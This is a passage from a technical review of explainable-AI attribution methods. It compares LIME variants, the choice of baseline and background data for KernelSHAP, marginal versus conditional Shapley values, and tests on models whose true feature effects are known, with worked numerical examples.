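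In Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas, the coefficients of a linear model in the default version don't depend on the bandwidth, so tuning it can't correct them. Selecting samples without randomness removes the variation between runs, but as long as the features are binned, the surrogate still can't distinguish a flat of 81 square metres from one of 99.

The case for drawing samples close to the instance, as GLIME does, is stronger. Suppose there are ten features, the samples are centred on the instance with a standard deviation of 1, and the user wants a neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting the samples to get this neighbourhood requires a bandwidth of about 0.2. The average weight of a sample is about $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million, so all 5,000 samples together weigh about 0.0005. A ridge penalty of 1 is far larger than this total and shrinks every coefficient almost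 to zero. Drawing the samples from the narrow distribution instead gives each of them full weight.

To define locality for a surrogate, Laugel and colleagues (2018) proposed LSLIME, which searches outward from the instance until it finds a nearby decision boundary and takes its samples there. *ABLE* (Khadka, Shree and colleagues, 2025) similarly adds a little noise to the instance, then pushes each noisy copy just across the boundary and back again. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to the resulting pairs of points on either side of the boundary.

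Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets, with three kinds of neural network for each. They report that it had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 cases, ahead of LIME, GLIME, US-LIME and CALIME, a LIME variant whose samples preserve causal relationships between features. ABLE was the most stable in 12 cases and tied for first in another four. However, they tested four versions of ABLE, which gave it more chances to come first.

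All 18 cases were classification tasks. ABLE can't run on a model that predicts a price, because there is no class to flip. A user could define "above 1,000 dollars" as a class, but the surrogate would then describe where the predicted price crosses 1,000 dollars. For an item valued at 5,000 dollars, the features involved in that crossing may have little to do with the item's price.

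## How the choice of baseline and background data changes Shapley values

Changing only the background data can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the function $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$ and the instance $(16, 4)$, where the output is $16 - 16 = 0$. The paper's running example is car insurance, so we can read the output as a risk score that determines a customer's premium.

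The two features are independent and the function adds a term for each, so the order in which features join a coalition makes no difference. Feature 2's Shapley value is its own term minus the average of that term over the background data:

$$\phi_2 = -4^2 - \mathbb{E}[-X_2^2] = \mathbb{E}[X_2^2] - 16 .$$

If the background values are uniform between $a$ and $b$, the average of $X_2^2$ is $(a^2 + ab + b^2)/3$.

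| Background values of feature 2 | Average of $X_2$ | Average of $X_2^2$ | Attribution of feature 2 | Slope at $x_2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform from 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 13 | −3 | −8 |
| uniform from 2 to 8 | 5 | 28 | +12 | −8 |

Both attributions are exact. The risk score falls as feature 2 rises. A value of 4 is above average in the narrower background, so feature 2 lowers this customer's score relative to the average customer's. The same value is below average in the wider background, so there it raises the score. If feature 2's upper limit in the background were about 5.7, its attribution would be zero.

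A customer who reads "+12" may try to lower feature 2, but lowering it from 4 to 3 would raise the score from 0 to 7. Vo and colleagues recommend that insurers instead suggest a specific change and state the resulting prediction.

KernelSHAP's exact result for several background rows is the average of the results for each row alone, which also hides a lot of variation. A row with the value $b$ gives feature 2 an attribution of $b^2 - 16$, which ranges from −12 to +48 in the wider background. The average is +12, but a third of those rows give a negative attribution.

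### One baseline or many

With a single baseline, a feature that has the same value in the instance and the baseline always gets a Shapley value of zero. Swapping one value for the other leaves the input unchanged, so the feature changes no coalition's value and the null-player property applies. If the baseline customer also has $x_2 = 4$, feature 2 gets zero despite its slope of −8. With a baseline of all zeros, a flat on floor 0 gets no attribution for its floor, even if the model lowers its prediction by 50,000 euros for ground-floor flats.

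Using the average row as the baseline can give different attributions from using all the rows. Consider a customer with $x_2 = 3.5$, which is the average in the narrower background. With the average row as the baseline, feature 2 gets an attribution of 0. With the full background, it gets $13 - 12.25 = 0.75$, which is the variance of $X_2$. The two results differ because the function is curved, and they would agree in a linear model.

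Even in a linear model, the background determines how much credit features with equal coefficients and values get. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is either 1 or 2, at the instance $(2, 2)$. If 90% of background rows have $x_1 = 2$ but only 10% have $x_2 = 2$, the attributions are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the model treats the two features identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the feature whose value is farther from its average should get more credit for the output's deviation from its average. The reply is convincing if the user wants to know what is unusual about this instance, but someone who reads the attributions as the model's sensitivity to each feature will be misled.

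Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested several baselines on simulated regression problems. In their introductory example, one feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its attributions average about 2 with a baseline of zero and about 0 with a baseline at the mean. For an instance where the feature has its average value of 2, the choice of baseline can therefore determine whether it ranks near the top or near the bottom.

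In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright trained neural networks to predict an outcome that was the sum of 12 equally strong effects plus noise. They measured how well the attributions for 1,000 test cases correlated with the true effects, and repeated each setting 200 times. Methods with a zero baseline did worse when the effects were nonlinear and the inputs were not centred on zero. Using the feature averages as the baseline largely fixed this, and methods that average over many baselines did about equally well. The many-baseline methods did better in another test, where only 10 of 20 features mattered and the task was to pick them out.

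These results provide little direct evidence about KernelSHAP, because most of the methods work only on neural networks and model-agnostic SHAP was included as a comparison. The features were uncorrelated and did not interact. In a perfectly additive model, changing the baseline only shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same constant, which can't affect a correlation. The losses with a zero baseline therefore probably came from the methods' approximations, or from how the trained networks behaved near an all-zero input, which was unlike their training data.

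### Marginal and conditional values

When features depend on one another, the user also has to decide whether to draw replacement values from their distribution given the known values, as conditional Shapley values do, or to ignore that dependence, as KernelSHAP's marginal Shapley values do. Some papers call the conditional version observational and the marginal version interventional.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ ignores feature 2. Suppose both features follow a standard normal distribution and have correlation $r$. Then the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $r x_2$.

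| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| feature 2 | 0 | $r x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

In the marginal column, adding feature 2 never changes the value, so feature 1 gets $x_1$ and feature 2 gets 0. In the conditional column, feature 2 adds $r x_2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore $r x_2/2$, which leaves $x_1 - r x_2/2$ for feature 1.

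Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its size alone, and size has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of rooms. One flat is of average size, but its number of rooms is two standard deviations above average. The predicted price is average, and both marginal attributions are zero. The conditional attributions are +0.8 for rooms and −0.8 for size. They describe what an observer learns rather than how the model calculates the price, because the number of rooms suggests a large flat and the size then turns out to be smaller than expected.

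### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should treat the inputs as causes of the output. To find the effect of size, we would set the size and leave the other inputs alone. Entering a different size into the computer doesn't change the number of rooms entered, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, which the marginal value function averages over. The argument doesn't depend on how size and rooms affect each other in real buildings, because it concerns only what the computer does with its inputs.

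Janzing and colleagues reverse the usual view of KernelSHAP. They think Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the right definition, and that attempts to improve KernelSHAP by estimating the conditional version make it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the problem with conditional values arises even in a simple regression. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional Shapley values were also nonzero for the other seven. One of those seven was the patient's sex, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

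Sundararajan and Najmi also found that taking conditional averages directly from the data can fail. If no other row shares an exact feature value with the instance, any one feature identifies the instance. The first feature in each ordering then gets the whole difference from the average output, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but they got different attributions when they counted values within 0.1 and within 0.2 standard deviations as matches, and they saw no clear way to choose the threshold.

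### Rows that could not exist

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), however, warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional Shapley values, which are their standard for accuracy. For a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is always its slope times its distance from the average, which Janzing and colleagues would call correct. The two groups disagree about which quantity to estimate, so a more accurate estimator can't resolve the disagreement.

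A stronger argument is that KernelSHAP can feed the model impossible rows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Suppose the three features are a room's length, width and area. To find the value of the coalition of length and width, KernelSHAP keeps a length of 5 metres and a width of 4 metres, and takes the area from another row, for example 35 square metres. The resulting row describes a room that can't exist. The model's training data contained nothing like it, so the output may be arbitrary.

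This matters more for real-valued outputs than for probabilities. Suppose two thermometers always show the same temperature $t$, and electricity demand rises by one unit per degree. The model

$$f(t_1, t_2) = t_1 + k\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

predicts demand equally well for every value of $k$, because the bracket is zero in every real row. On a day one degree warmer than average, the marginal attributions are $1 + k$ and $-k$. If $k$ happens to be 100, they are 101 and −100. They still sum to 1. If the model returned probabilities, no attribution could be larger than 1 in absolute value. The conditional attributions are 0.5 for each thermometer whatever $k$ is, because they depend only on outputs for rows that can occur.

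Supporters of marginal values can answer that 101 and −100 correctly describe this model. If the first thermometer breaks and reads one degree too high, the prediction jumps by 101. An engineer worried about faulty sensors needs to know that, but someone who asks why today's forecast is slightly above average doesn't. Marginal values also let a dishonest developer disguise a model by changing its outputs for impossible rows without changing any real prediction.

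### Letting the question decide

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on their purpose. It recommends marginal values for explaining what a particular model does, and conditional values for learning about the process that generated the data.

Their linear example shows how conditional Shapley values spread credit across correlated features. The model is $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, every feature is standard normal, and the instance is $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional attributions become 1, 2.45 and 2.55, while the marginal ones stay the same. Each of the two correlated features largely predicts the other, so they get nearly equal credit despite their different coefficients.

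Chen and colleagues tested their advice on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal Shapley values. This was nearly inevitable because the log-odds are a linear function of the features, so setting one feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's marginal attribution.

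In the other task, which had a real-valued output, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso, a linear regression that drops many features, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value. At every cutoff in the list, ranking by conditional values found more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal values. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and the marginal values of the genes it drops are zero. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, whose penalty tends to keep correlated features together, also reduced this problem by spreading the credit without conditional values.

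Using a health survey of 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional Shapley values gave it credit. Sundararajan and Najmi would count this as an error. Chen and colleagues suggest it could help detect when a model depends on a sensitive feature through related features, even though it does not take the sensitive feature as input. They note that simpler tools, such as a correlation analysis, can also detect this.

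Kumar and colleagues are less optimistic, because conditional values also depend on which features the user lists. The order example from the first section assigned 2 euros to knowing the price, 1 euro to knowing the quantity and 5 euros to knowing both. Suppose these are conditional values, and someone adds a column that records the same quantity in dozens.

| Features in the explanation | Price | Quantity | Quantity in dozens |
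|---|---|---|---|
| price and quantity | 3 | 2 | not included |
| all three | 3.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The extra column adds no information, but the total credit for quantity falls from 2 to 1.67 euros and price gains the difference. With marginal values, a column the model doesn't use gets zero and leaves the other attributions unchanged.

One proposed remedy is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the size of a flat determines its number of rooms, size always comes first, and the number of rooms gets zero attribution in the model that uses only size. If the number of rooms determined size, it would get the full $r x_2$ instead of half. Kumar and colleagues regard this dependence on the user's causal knowledge as a significant limitation.

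Chen and colleagues' advice seems the most useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of impossible rows. An applicant who wants to know how a bank's model treated them should get marginal values, but for a flexible model these may depend on outputs for people who couldn't exist. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 for this reason.

### Estimating conditional values

Users who want conditional values have to estimate how the features depend on one another. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, present software for R and Python that offers about ten ways to do this. Some of them generate replacement values that fit the known features. The simplest assumes that all features are jointly normal, in which case the absent features $\bar S$ have the average

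$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S) ,$$

where $\mu$ contains the averages and $\Sigma$ the covariances. With two standard normal features, this reduces to the $r x_2$ used above. Another method keeps real training rows and gives more weight to those that resemble the instance on the known features, though it still splices the instance's values into them.

The package can also estimate the conditional average without generating rows. It trains a second model to predict the first model's output from the known features alone, which works because a regression that minimises squared error estimates a conditional average. This requires either a separate model for each coalition, which soon means too many models, or one larger model that handles all coalitions.

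Jullum and colleagues compare these estimates on real data using the average squared difference between the full prediction $f(x)$ and the estimated value of each coalition. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate can score above zero. In the flats example, a perfect estimate for the coalition that contains only rooms has an expected score of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, because the number of rooms doesn't fully determine the size. The marginal value has an expected score of 1. The score can therefore rank methods but doesn't show how close the best one is to the truth. Errors in different coalitions may also cancel in the final attributions. Jullum and colleagues still consider the score a decent guide, because an earlier simulation study found that methods with lower scores usually had more accurate conditional Shapley values.

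The score can't show whether to use conditional values at all, because it measures how well the output is predicted from partial information. Conditional values are defined as that prediction, so marginal values will score worse whenever the dependence between features matters.

### When an average of zero hides a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many instances and drop the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can discard a feature the output depends on, even when the feature's average is exactly zero. They construct a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring. Feature 1 has a marginal attribution of zero at every point on the ring, although the output depends on it there.

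A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model uses a building's type and district to predict its heating costs, in hundreds of euros above or below the average. Each type exists in only two of the four districts, and the eight real combinations are equally common. The table gives the model's outputs, with brackets around combinations that don't exist.

| Building type | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 |
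|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | (3) | (3) |
| B | (−3) | 1 | 1 | (−3) |
| C | (3) | (3) | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | (−3) | (−3) | 1 |

For real buildings, the type alone determines the output. A building of type A in district 1 has an output of −1. With neither feature known, the average output is 0. With only the type known, KernelSHAP averages the whole first row, including the two impossible combinations, and gets 1. With only the district known, it gets 0. Building type therefore adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, while the district's is −1. The same cancellation occurs for all eight real combinations, so a scientist relying on these values would drop building type, the feature that determines the output.

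Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP, then using the shuffled rows both as background data and as the instances to explain. In the example, all 16 combinations now appear. Building type still gets an attribution of 0 for the combinations in the original data, but it gets 2 or −2 for the others, so its average absolute attribution is 1. The researchers prove that if a feature's attribution is zero for every combination of values in this larger set, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in the set.

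Attributions are rarely exactly zero, so another version of the result covers small averages for models with outputs between 0 and 1. If a model has $d$ features and one of them has an average absolute attribution of at most $\varepsilon$ on shuffled data, some function that ignores that feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. For KernelSHAP, the bound includes an extra term for sampling error.

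This guarantee is weak for typical regression models. Suppose a model with ten features predicts prices between 0 and 1 million euros, and one feature has an average attribution of 100 euros. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.0001, so the bound on the mean squared error is $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. Its square root is 0.1, or 100,000 euros. To guarantee a typical error below 10,000 euros, the average attribution would have to be at most 1 euro. If the outputs have no known limits, the theorem gives no bound. The error is an average over shuffled rows, and it may be larger for real rows if they make up only a small part of the shuffled data.

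The researchers don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for selecting features, since better methods exist, but they offer their repair for people who use it anyway. The repair may lead those people to keep more features than necessary, because a feature that affects the model's output only for impossible combinations of feature values still gets a nonzero average.

### Comparing an instance with its neighbours

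KernelSHAP normally compares an instance with the whole background, however different the other rows are. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021), proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows close to the instance:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_b w_b\, f\big(x_S, x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_b w_b}, \qquad w_b = \exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S}, x^{(b)}_{\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big) .$$

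Here $D$ is the distance between the instance and the background row, measured on the absent features, and $\sigma$ is a bandwidth. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary KernelSHAP values. As the bandwidth shrinks, the attributions go to zero, because the instance is then compared only with near copies of itself. Users can try many bandwidths without rerunning the model, since only the weights change.

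The researchers applied the method to a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. On one hot day, the temperature was 0.82 on a scale where the median day was 0.50. Ordinary KernelSHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative one. The correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 across all the data, but −0.08 among days with temperatures within 0.05 of this day's. In a model of Boston house prices, the attribution for the share of lower-status residents similarly changed from negative to positive for one home. That share had a correlation of −0.76 with price overall, but +0.15 among areas with a similar share.

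These reversals are plausible, but the local correlations are weak and describe the data rather than the model. A better test measured how well the attributions predict the model's outputs when some feature values change. Over 400 runs on data about bicycle rentals, house prices and iris flowers, small bandwidths gave significantly better predictions for inputs near the instance. The advantage was smaller in datasets with more features, where closeness is harder to measure meaningfully.

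Nearby background rows also make impossible combinations less common. If two flats are almost identical, swapping their numbers of rooms will rarely produce a strange flat. Classifiers trained to distinguish real rows from spliced ones did significantly worse when the bandwidth was small. Unlike conditional values, marginal Neighbourhood SHAP still gives zero to features that the model doesn't use. However, the user has to choose a distance and a bandwidth, and the results become more variable where data are sparse.

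Neighbourhood SHAP compares a customer's score with the neighbours' average, so it does not measure the slope, even with a small bandwidth. In the insurance example, suppose the neighbours' values of feature 2 are spread evenly from 3 to 5. The average of $X_2^2$ is then 16.33, so feature 2 gets +0.33, although the slope is still −8 and a small increase in the feature would lower the score. The effects of neighbours above and below 4 nearly cancel, and the remainder comes from the curvature of the function.

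### Reporting the choice

No background suits every question, so users have to choose rows that match the question they are asking. A homeowner who asks why their flat is cheaper than others in the same district needs background flats from that district. As with the auction, a reference value alone doesn't determine which rows to use.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions, so that researchers report the mathematical choices behind their numbers. For KernelSHAP, these are mainly the value function and the baseline or background data, and for LIME, the distribution of the samples. A report on the insurance customer would have to state that the attribution of −3 uses independent draws and background values uniform from 2 to 5. An insurer whose customers range from 2 to 8 could then see that −3 doesn't apply to its customers and calculate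 +12 instead.

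## Tests on models whose true feature effects are known

Researchers can check an explanation method for mistakes by running it on a model whose correct attributions they already know. Usually they pick a simple formula, such as a sum with one term per feature, read the correct attributions off it and measure how far the method's attributions are from them. These tests can reveal errors that nobody would notice on a complex model. They can also make a working method look broken, because even a simple formula has more than one set of correct attributions.

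### Three correct answers for one flat

Suppose a model prices flats at 5,000 euros per square metre plus 20,000 euros per floor. One flat has 65 square metres and is on the fourth floor. The average flat has 60 square metres and is on the second.

| What counts as correct | Size | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| slope | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| slope × value | 325,000 | 80,000 |
| slope × distance from the average | 25,000 | 40,000 |

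KernelSHAP returns exactly the values in the last row. A researcher who takes the middle row as the truth will find that KernelSHAP ranks the two features in the wrong order.

Published tests use all three definitions, so a low score may only be the "disagreement without error" that Sarpong and Commey describe. But a method that misses the quantity it is meant to estimate has made an error under any definition.

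Interactions add another choice, because a term such as $x_1x_2$ belongs to both features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe how to split a function into a constant, a term $f_i$ for each feature, a term for each pair and so on, where each term contains only what the smaller ones leave unexplained. If the features are independent, the Shapley value gives each feature an equal share of every term it appears in:

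$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|} .$$

This makes it possible to calculate the correct Shapley values for a test function with interactions. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) uses the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features that average zero. At the instance $(-0.095, -0.333)$, the slopes are 0.667 and 0.905, while the formula above gives Shapley values of −0.079 and −0.317. Raising either feature would raise the output, but the Shapley values are negative because both features are below average and lower the output from its average of 1. Both Shapley values would therefore appear to have the wrong sign in a test that treated the slopes as the true feature effects.

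Researchers also have to decide whether they are testing an explanation of the model or of the data. If they generate data from a formula and train a neural network on it, the network may learn something other than the formula. An explanation can then describe the network correctly and still disagree with the formula. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the formula itself as the model to be explained.

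### Sums of known terms

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 formulas with real-valued outputs and explained them directly. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of which had no effect on the output. Their terms used operations such as squares, logarithms, products and ratios, and some combined two or three features. The features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. LIME used 5,000 samples and did not bin features. KernelSHAP used a background of 100 rows that summarised the data, with feature selection switched off.

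They treated the value of a feature's term as the feature's correct attribution and converted each method's output to a comparable value. They multiplied each LIME coefficient by the feature's value and added the term's average back to each KernelSHAP attribution. Where features shared a term, they compared only the totals. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_4$ interact, the sum of their attributions should equal the sum of all the terms that contain either.

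Every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. KernelSHAP had the smallest error.

KernelSHAP's lead came partly from the test's design, because exact Shapley values would have had no error on any of these formulas. Once interacting features are grouped, each formula is a sum of functions that share no features. Additivity and the null-player property ensure that each function's attributions go only to its own features, and efficiency ensures that those attributions sum to the function's value minus its average. Adding the average back gives the correct total for the group, however the Shapley formula divides the credit within it.

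For the same reason, a different target can't explain KernelSHAP's errors. They must come from the estimation, for example from too few coalitions or a mismatch between the background rows and the averages added back. The growth of the errors with interactions is consistent with this. If a formula has no interactions, KernelSHAP's linear regression fits the coalition values perfectly, so a small sample is enough. Interactions leave residuals that average out only over many coalitions, and KernelSHAP samples just 4,096 by default for 1,024 features. The objection about targets therefore doesn't undermine the finding that KernelSHAP gets worse with more features and interactions.

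For the formula $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, KernelSHAP's reported error grew rapidly as one of the features approached zero. This is puzzling because the two features are in the same group, so the efficiency constraint should keep their total correct up to a constant. The most likely cause is numerical, because the logarithm and the ratio can become arbitrarily large in magnitude near zero.

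LIME's errors are harder to interpret. The term $x^2$ has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, and multiplying this slope by the feature's value gives 18, twice the term's actual value of 9. A LIME explanation with exactly the right slope would therefore appear to be off by 100%.

However, LIME failed to return any explanation for 61% of the formulas, compared with 9% for KernelSHAP, usually because it had sampled inputs for which the formula is undefined, such as those that require the logarithm of a negative number. These failures are a practical problem whatever the target. They also made LIME's average error look better for large numbers of features, because LIME succeeded only on the simpler formulas.

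Carmichael and Scheirer also trained two kinds of additive model on real data: generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and sums of small neural networks. The table gives the average cosine distance from the true contributions, which is 0 when two lists of attributions are proportional.

| Dataset | Output | Model | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | price | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
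| Boston housing | price | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | class | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | class | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO (loan repayment) | class | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO (loan repayment) | class | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |

This is weak evidence because it comes from only one regression dataset, but it gives no sign that prices are harder to explain than classes. The type of model affected LIME's results more than the type of output did.

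In the Boston data, for example, the neural network's predicted price for a town depended on the town's share of Black residents. LIME roughly matched the average size of this contribution but not how it varied between towns. Its typical error was three times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 0.13 times for KernelSHAP. Someone who used LIME to check the model for racial bias would have been badly misled.

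The test also included *shapr*, which estimates conditional Shapley values. It did worse than KernelSHAP on the Boston data, with distances of 0.111 and 0.209. The housing features depend on one another, so that gap may arise because *shapr* has a different target. But *shapr* also did much worse on the synthetic formulas with interactions, where the features were independent, so that gap must be estimation error.

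A method's attributions can add up to roughly the right prediction even when the individual attributions are wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the methods by how well they reproduced the prediction and by how accurate their attributions were. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.995 for the Boston GAM, but only 0.351 for the Boston neural network. In an example from Hammer and colleagues, where $y = x_1 + 3x_2$, incorrect slopes of 7 and 0 give the same prediction at $(2, 4)$ as the correct slopes of 1 and 3, since both add up to 14.

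### Why linear regressions scored higher than classifiers

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between real-valued and class outputs in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets with 3 to 15 features, and two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and naive Bayes, on another 20 datasets. For the classifiers, they explained the log-odds rather than the probability. The explained output of all three models is a sum of one term per feature.

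They took each feature's term in the model as its correct attribution. For the two regressions, this term is the coefficient times the feature's value. They ran the official LIME and KernelSHAP packages with 5,000 samples, ranked the features by the absolute size of their attributions, and calculated the rank correlation with the correct attributions. They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output.

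| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and KernelSHAP pass the test for linear regression, but that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification. They suggest that linear surrogates may be poorly suited to class probabilities, or that the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither explanation holds for logistic regression, whose log-odds are a linear function of the features, like the output of a linear regression. Both algorithms handle the two outputs the same way.

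Categorical features explain the gap much better. On the six classification datasets without them, the logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for KernelSHAP. On the other 14, both methods average 0.01.

The researchers turned each category into its own on/off column. Suppose a loan applicant belongs to one of three equally common occupational groups, A, B and C, with coefficients of 0.3, 2 and −2. For an applicant in group A, coefficient times value gives 0.3 for A and zero for the other two, because their columns are off. KernelSHAP instead compares each column with its average of one third:

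| Column | Coefficient × value | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A (on) | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| B (off) | 0 | −0.67 |
| C (off) | 0 | 0.67 |

The feature with the largest correct attribution now has the smallest Shapley value. KernelSHAP is correct that not being in group B puts this applicant below the average. LIME also compares the instance's value with other values, so it gives weight to columns that are off. A regression model with categorical features would have the same problem. The scores for linear regression also fell as Rahnama and colleagues converted more of the 40 features in a synthetic dataset into categories.

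Categories don't explain everything. On a spam dataset with 58 numerical features, LIME scored 0.856 and KernelSHAP only 0.223.

The scale of the features also matters, because coefficient times value depends on where the scale puts zero. Suppose energy demand rises by 2 units per degree Celsius. At 10 °C, coefficient times value is 20. If the model takes Fahrenheit instead, its predictions are the same, but the coefficient is 1.11, the temperature is 50 and the product is 55.6. A Shapley value doesn't change, because it uses the distance from the average. In the experiments, scaling the features from 0 to 1 instead of centring them on zero barely affected the classifiers' accuracy, but it lowered LIME's score for logistic regression from 0.258 to 0.165 and raised KernelSHAP's from 0.212 to 0.239.

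Even the high scores for linear regression should be interpreted with caution. KernelSHAP's scores there didn't change with the sample size, which may be because it has no sampling error on a sum of single-feature terms once it has evaluated enough different coalitions. The numerical features averaged zero, so each feature's Shapley value should have equalled its coefficient times its value, and KernelSHAP should have scored 1, not 0.92.

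When a model's output is a sum of one term per feature, permutation importance replaces a feature's value and so changes the output, on average, by the term's average minus its current value. This is the Shapley value with the sign reversed, so permutation importance and KernelSHAP should rank features identically by absolute size if they use the same background rows. Yet on the Quakes dataset KernelSHAP scored 0.845 and permutation importance −0.105, while permutation importance scored higher on several other datasets. These differences must come from the background rows, the treatment of signs or some other detail of the set-up, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that additive explanations have an advantage for linear regression.

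On the linear regressions, LIME and KernelSHAP had cosine similarities of only 0.05 and 0.08 with the true values, probably because of how signs were handled. Cosine similarity takes signs into account, and two lists of positive numbers in almost the same order can hardly score that low. Comparing unsigned attributions with signed true values would produce such low scores.

Most of the difference between the regression and classifier results comes from how this study defined the correct answer for categorical features. The results therefore don't show that LIME and KernelSHAP work better on regression models than on classifiers.

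### Effects in the data

Many users want to use data to learn about the world, and treat an explanation of the model as if it were an explanation of the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, for example that a feature with a positive SHAP value has a positive effect on the outcome, and another 15% used ambiguous language.

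To test this practice, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features, using a linear formula with some noise to determine which were approved. They trained a neural network to predict the approvals, with 86% accuracy, and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. They then compared the explanations with each feature's effect in the simulated data, rather than its effect in the network, to check whether the explanations had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones.

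SHAP did worse than LIME on all three measures. On signs and rankings, it did no better than random numbers. The test was repeated on 100 simulated datasets with independent features and linear decision rules. On those with more than 20 features, SHAP got fewer than half of the signs right and LIME got about half.

The SHAP result is roughly what exact Shapley values should produce for a linear model. As Ragodos and colleagues explain, a Shapley value has the opposite sign to the slope whenever the feature is below its average, which happens half the time if the feature's distribution is symmetric. The outcomes here were yes-or-no decisions, but the same holds when the outcome is a price.

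Because of the objection about targets, the sign test fails as a criticism of SHAP's explanation of the model. It still holds as a criticism of the business papers, which were meant to find slopes but used numbers that aren't slopes.

LIME's sign errors are harder to explain, because the researchers had turned off binning, and without it LIME is meant to estimate slopes. One possible reason is that a classifier's probability is almost flat near 0 or 1, which makes the sign of a small slope easy to get wrong. A regression model's output doesn't necessarily flatten in this way.

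Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average turns the value back into a slope. In the loan simulation, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. Other causes kept the correlation below 1. Explanations improved when the network predicted better, but they remained imperfect even for a network that separated approved from rejected applicants almost perfectly.

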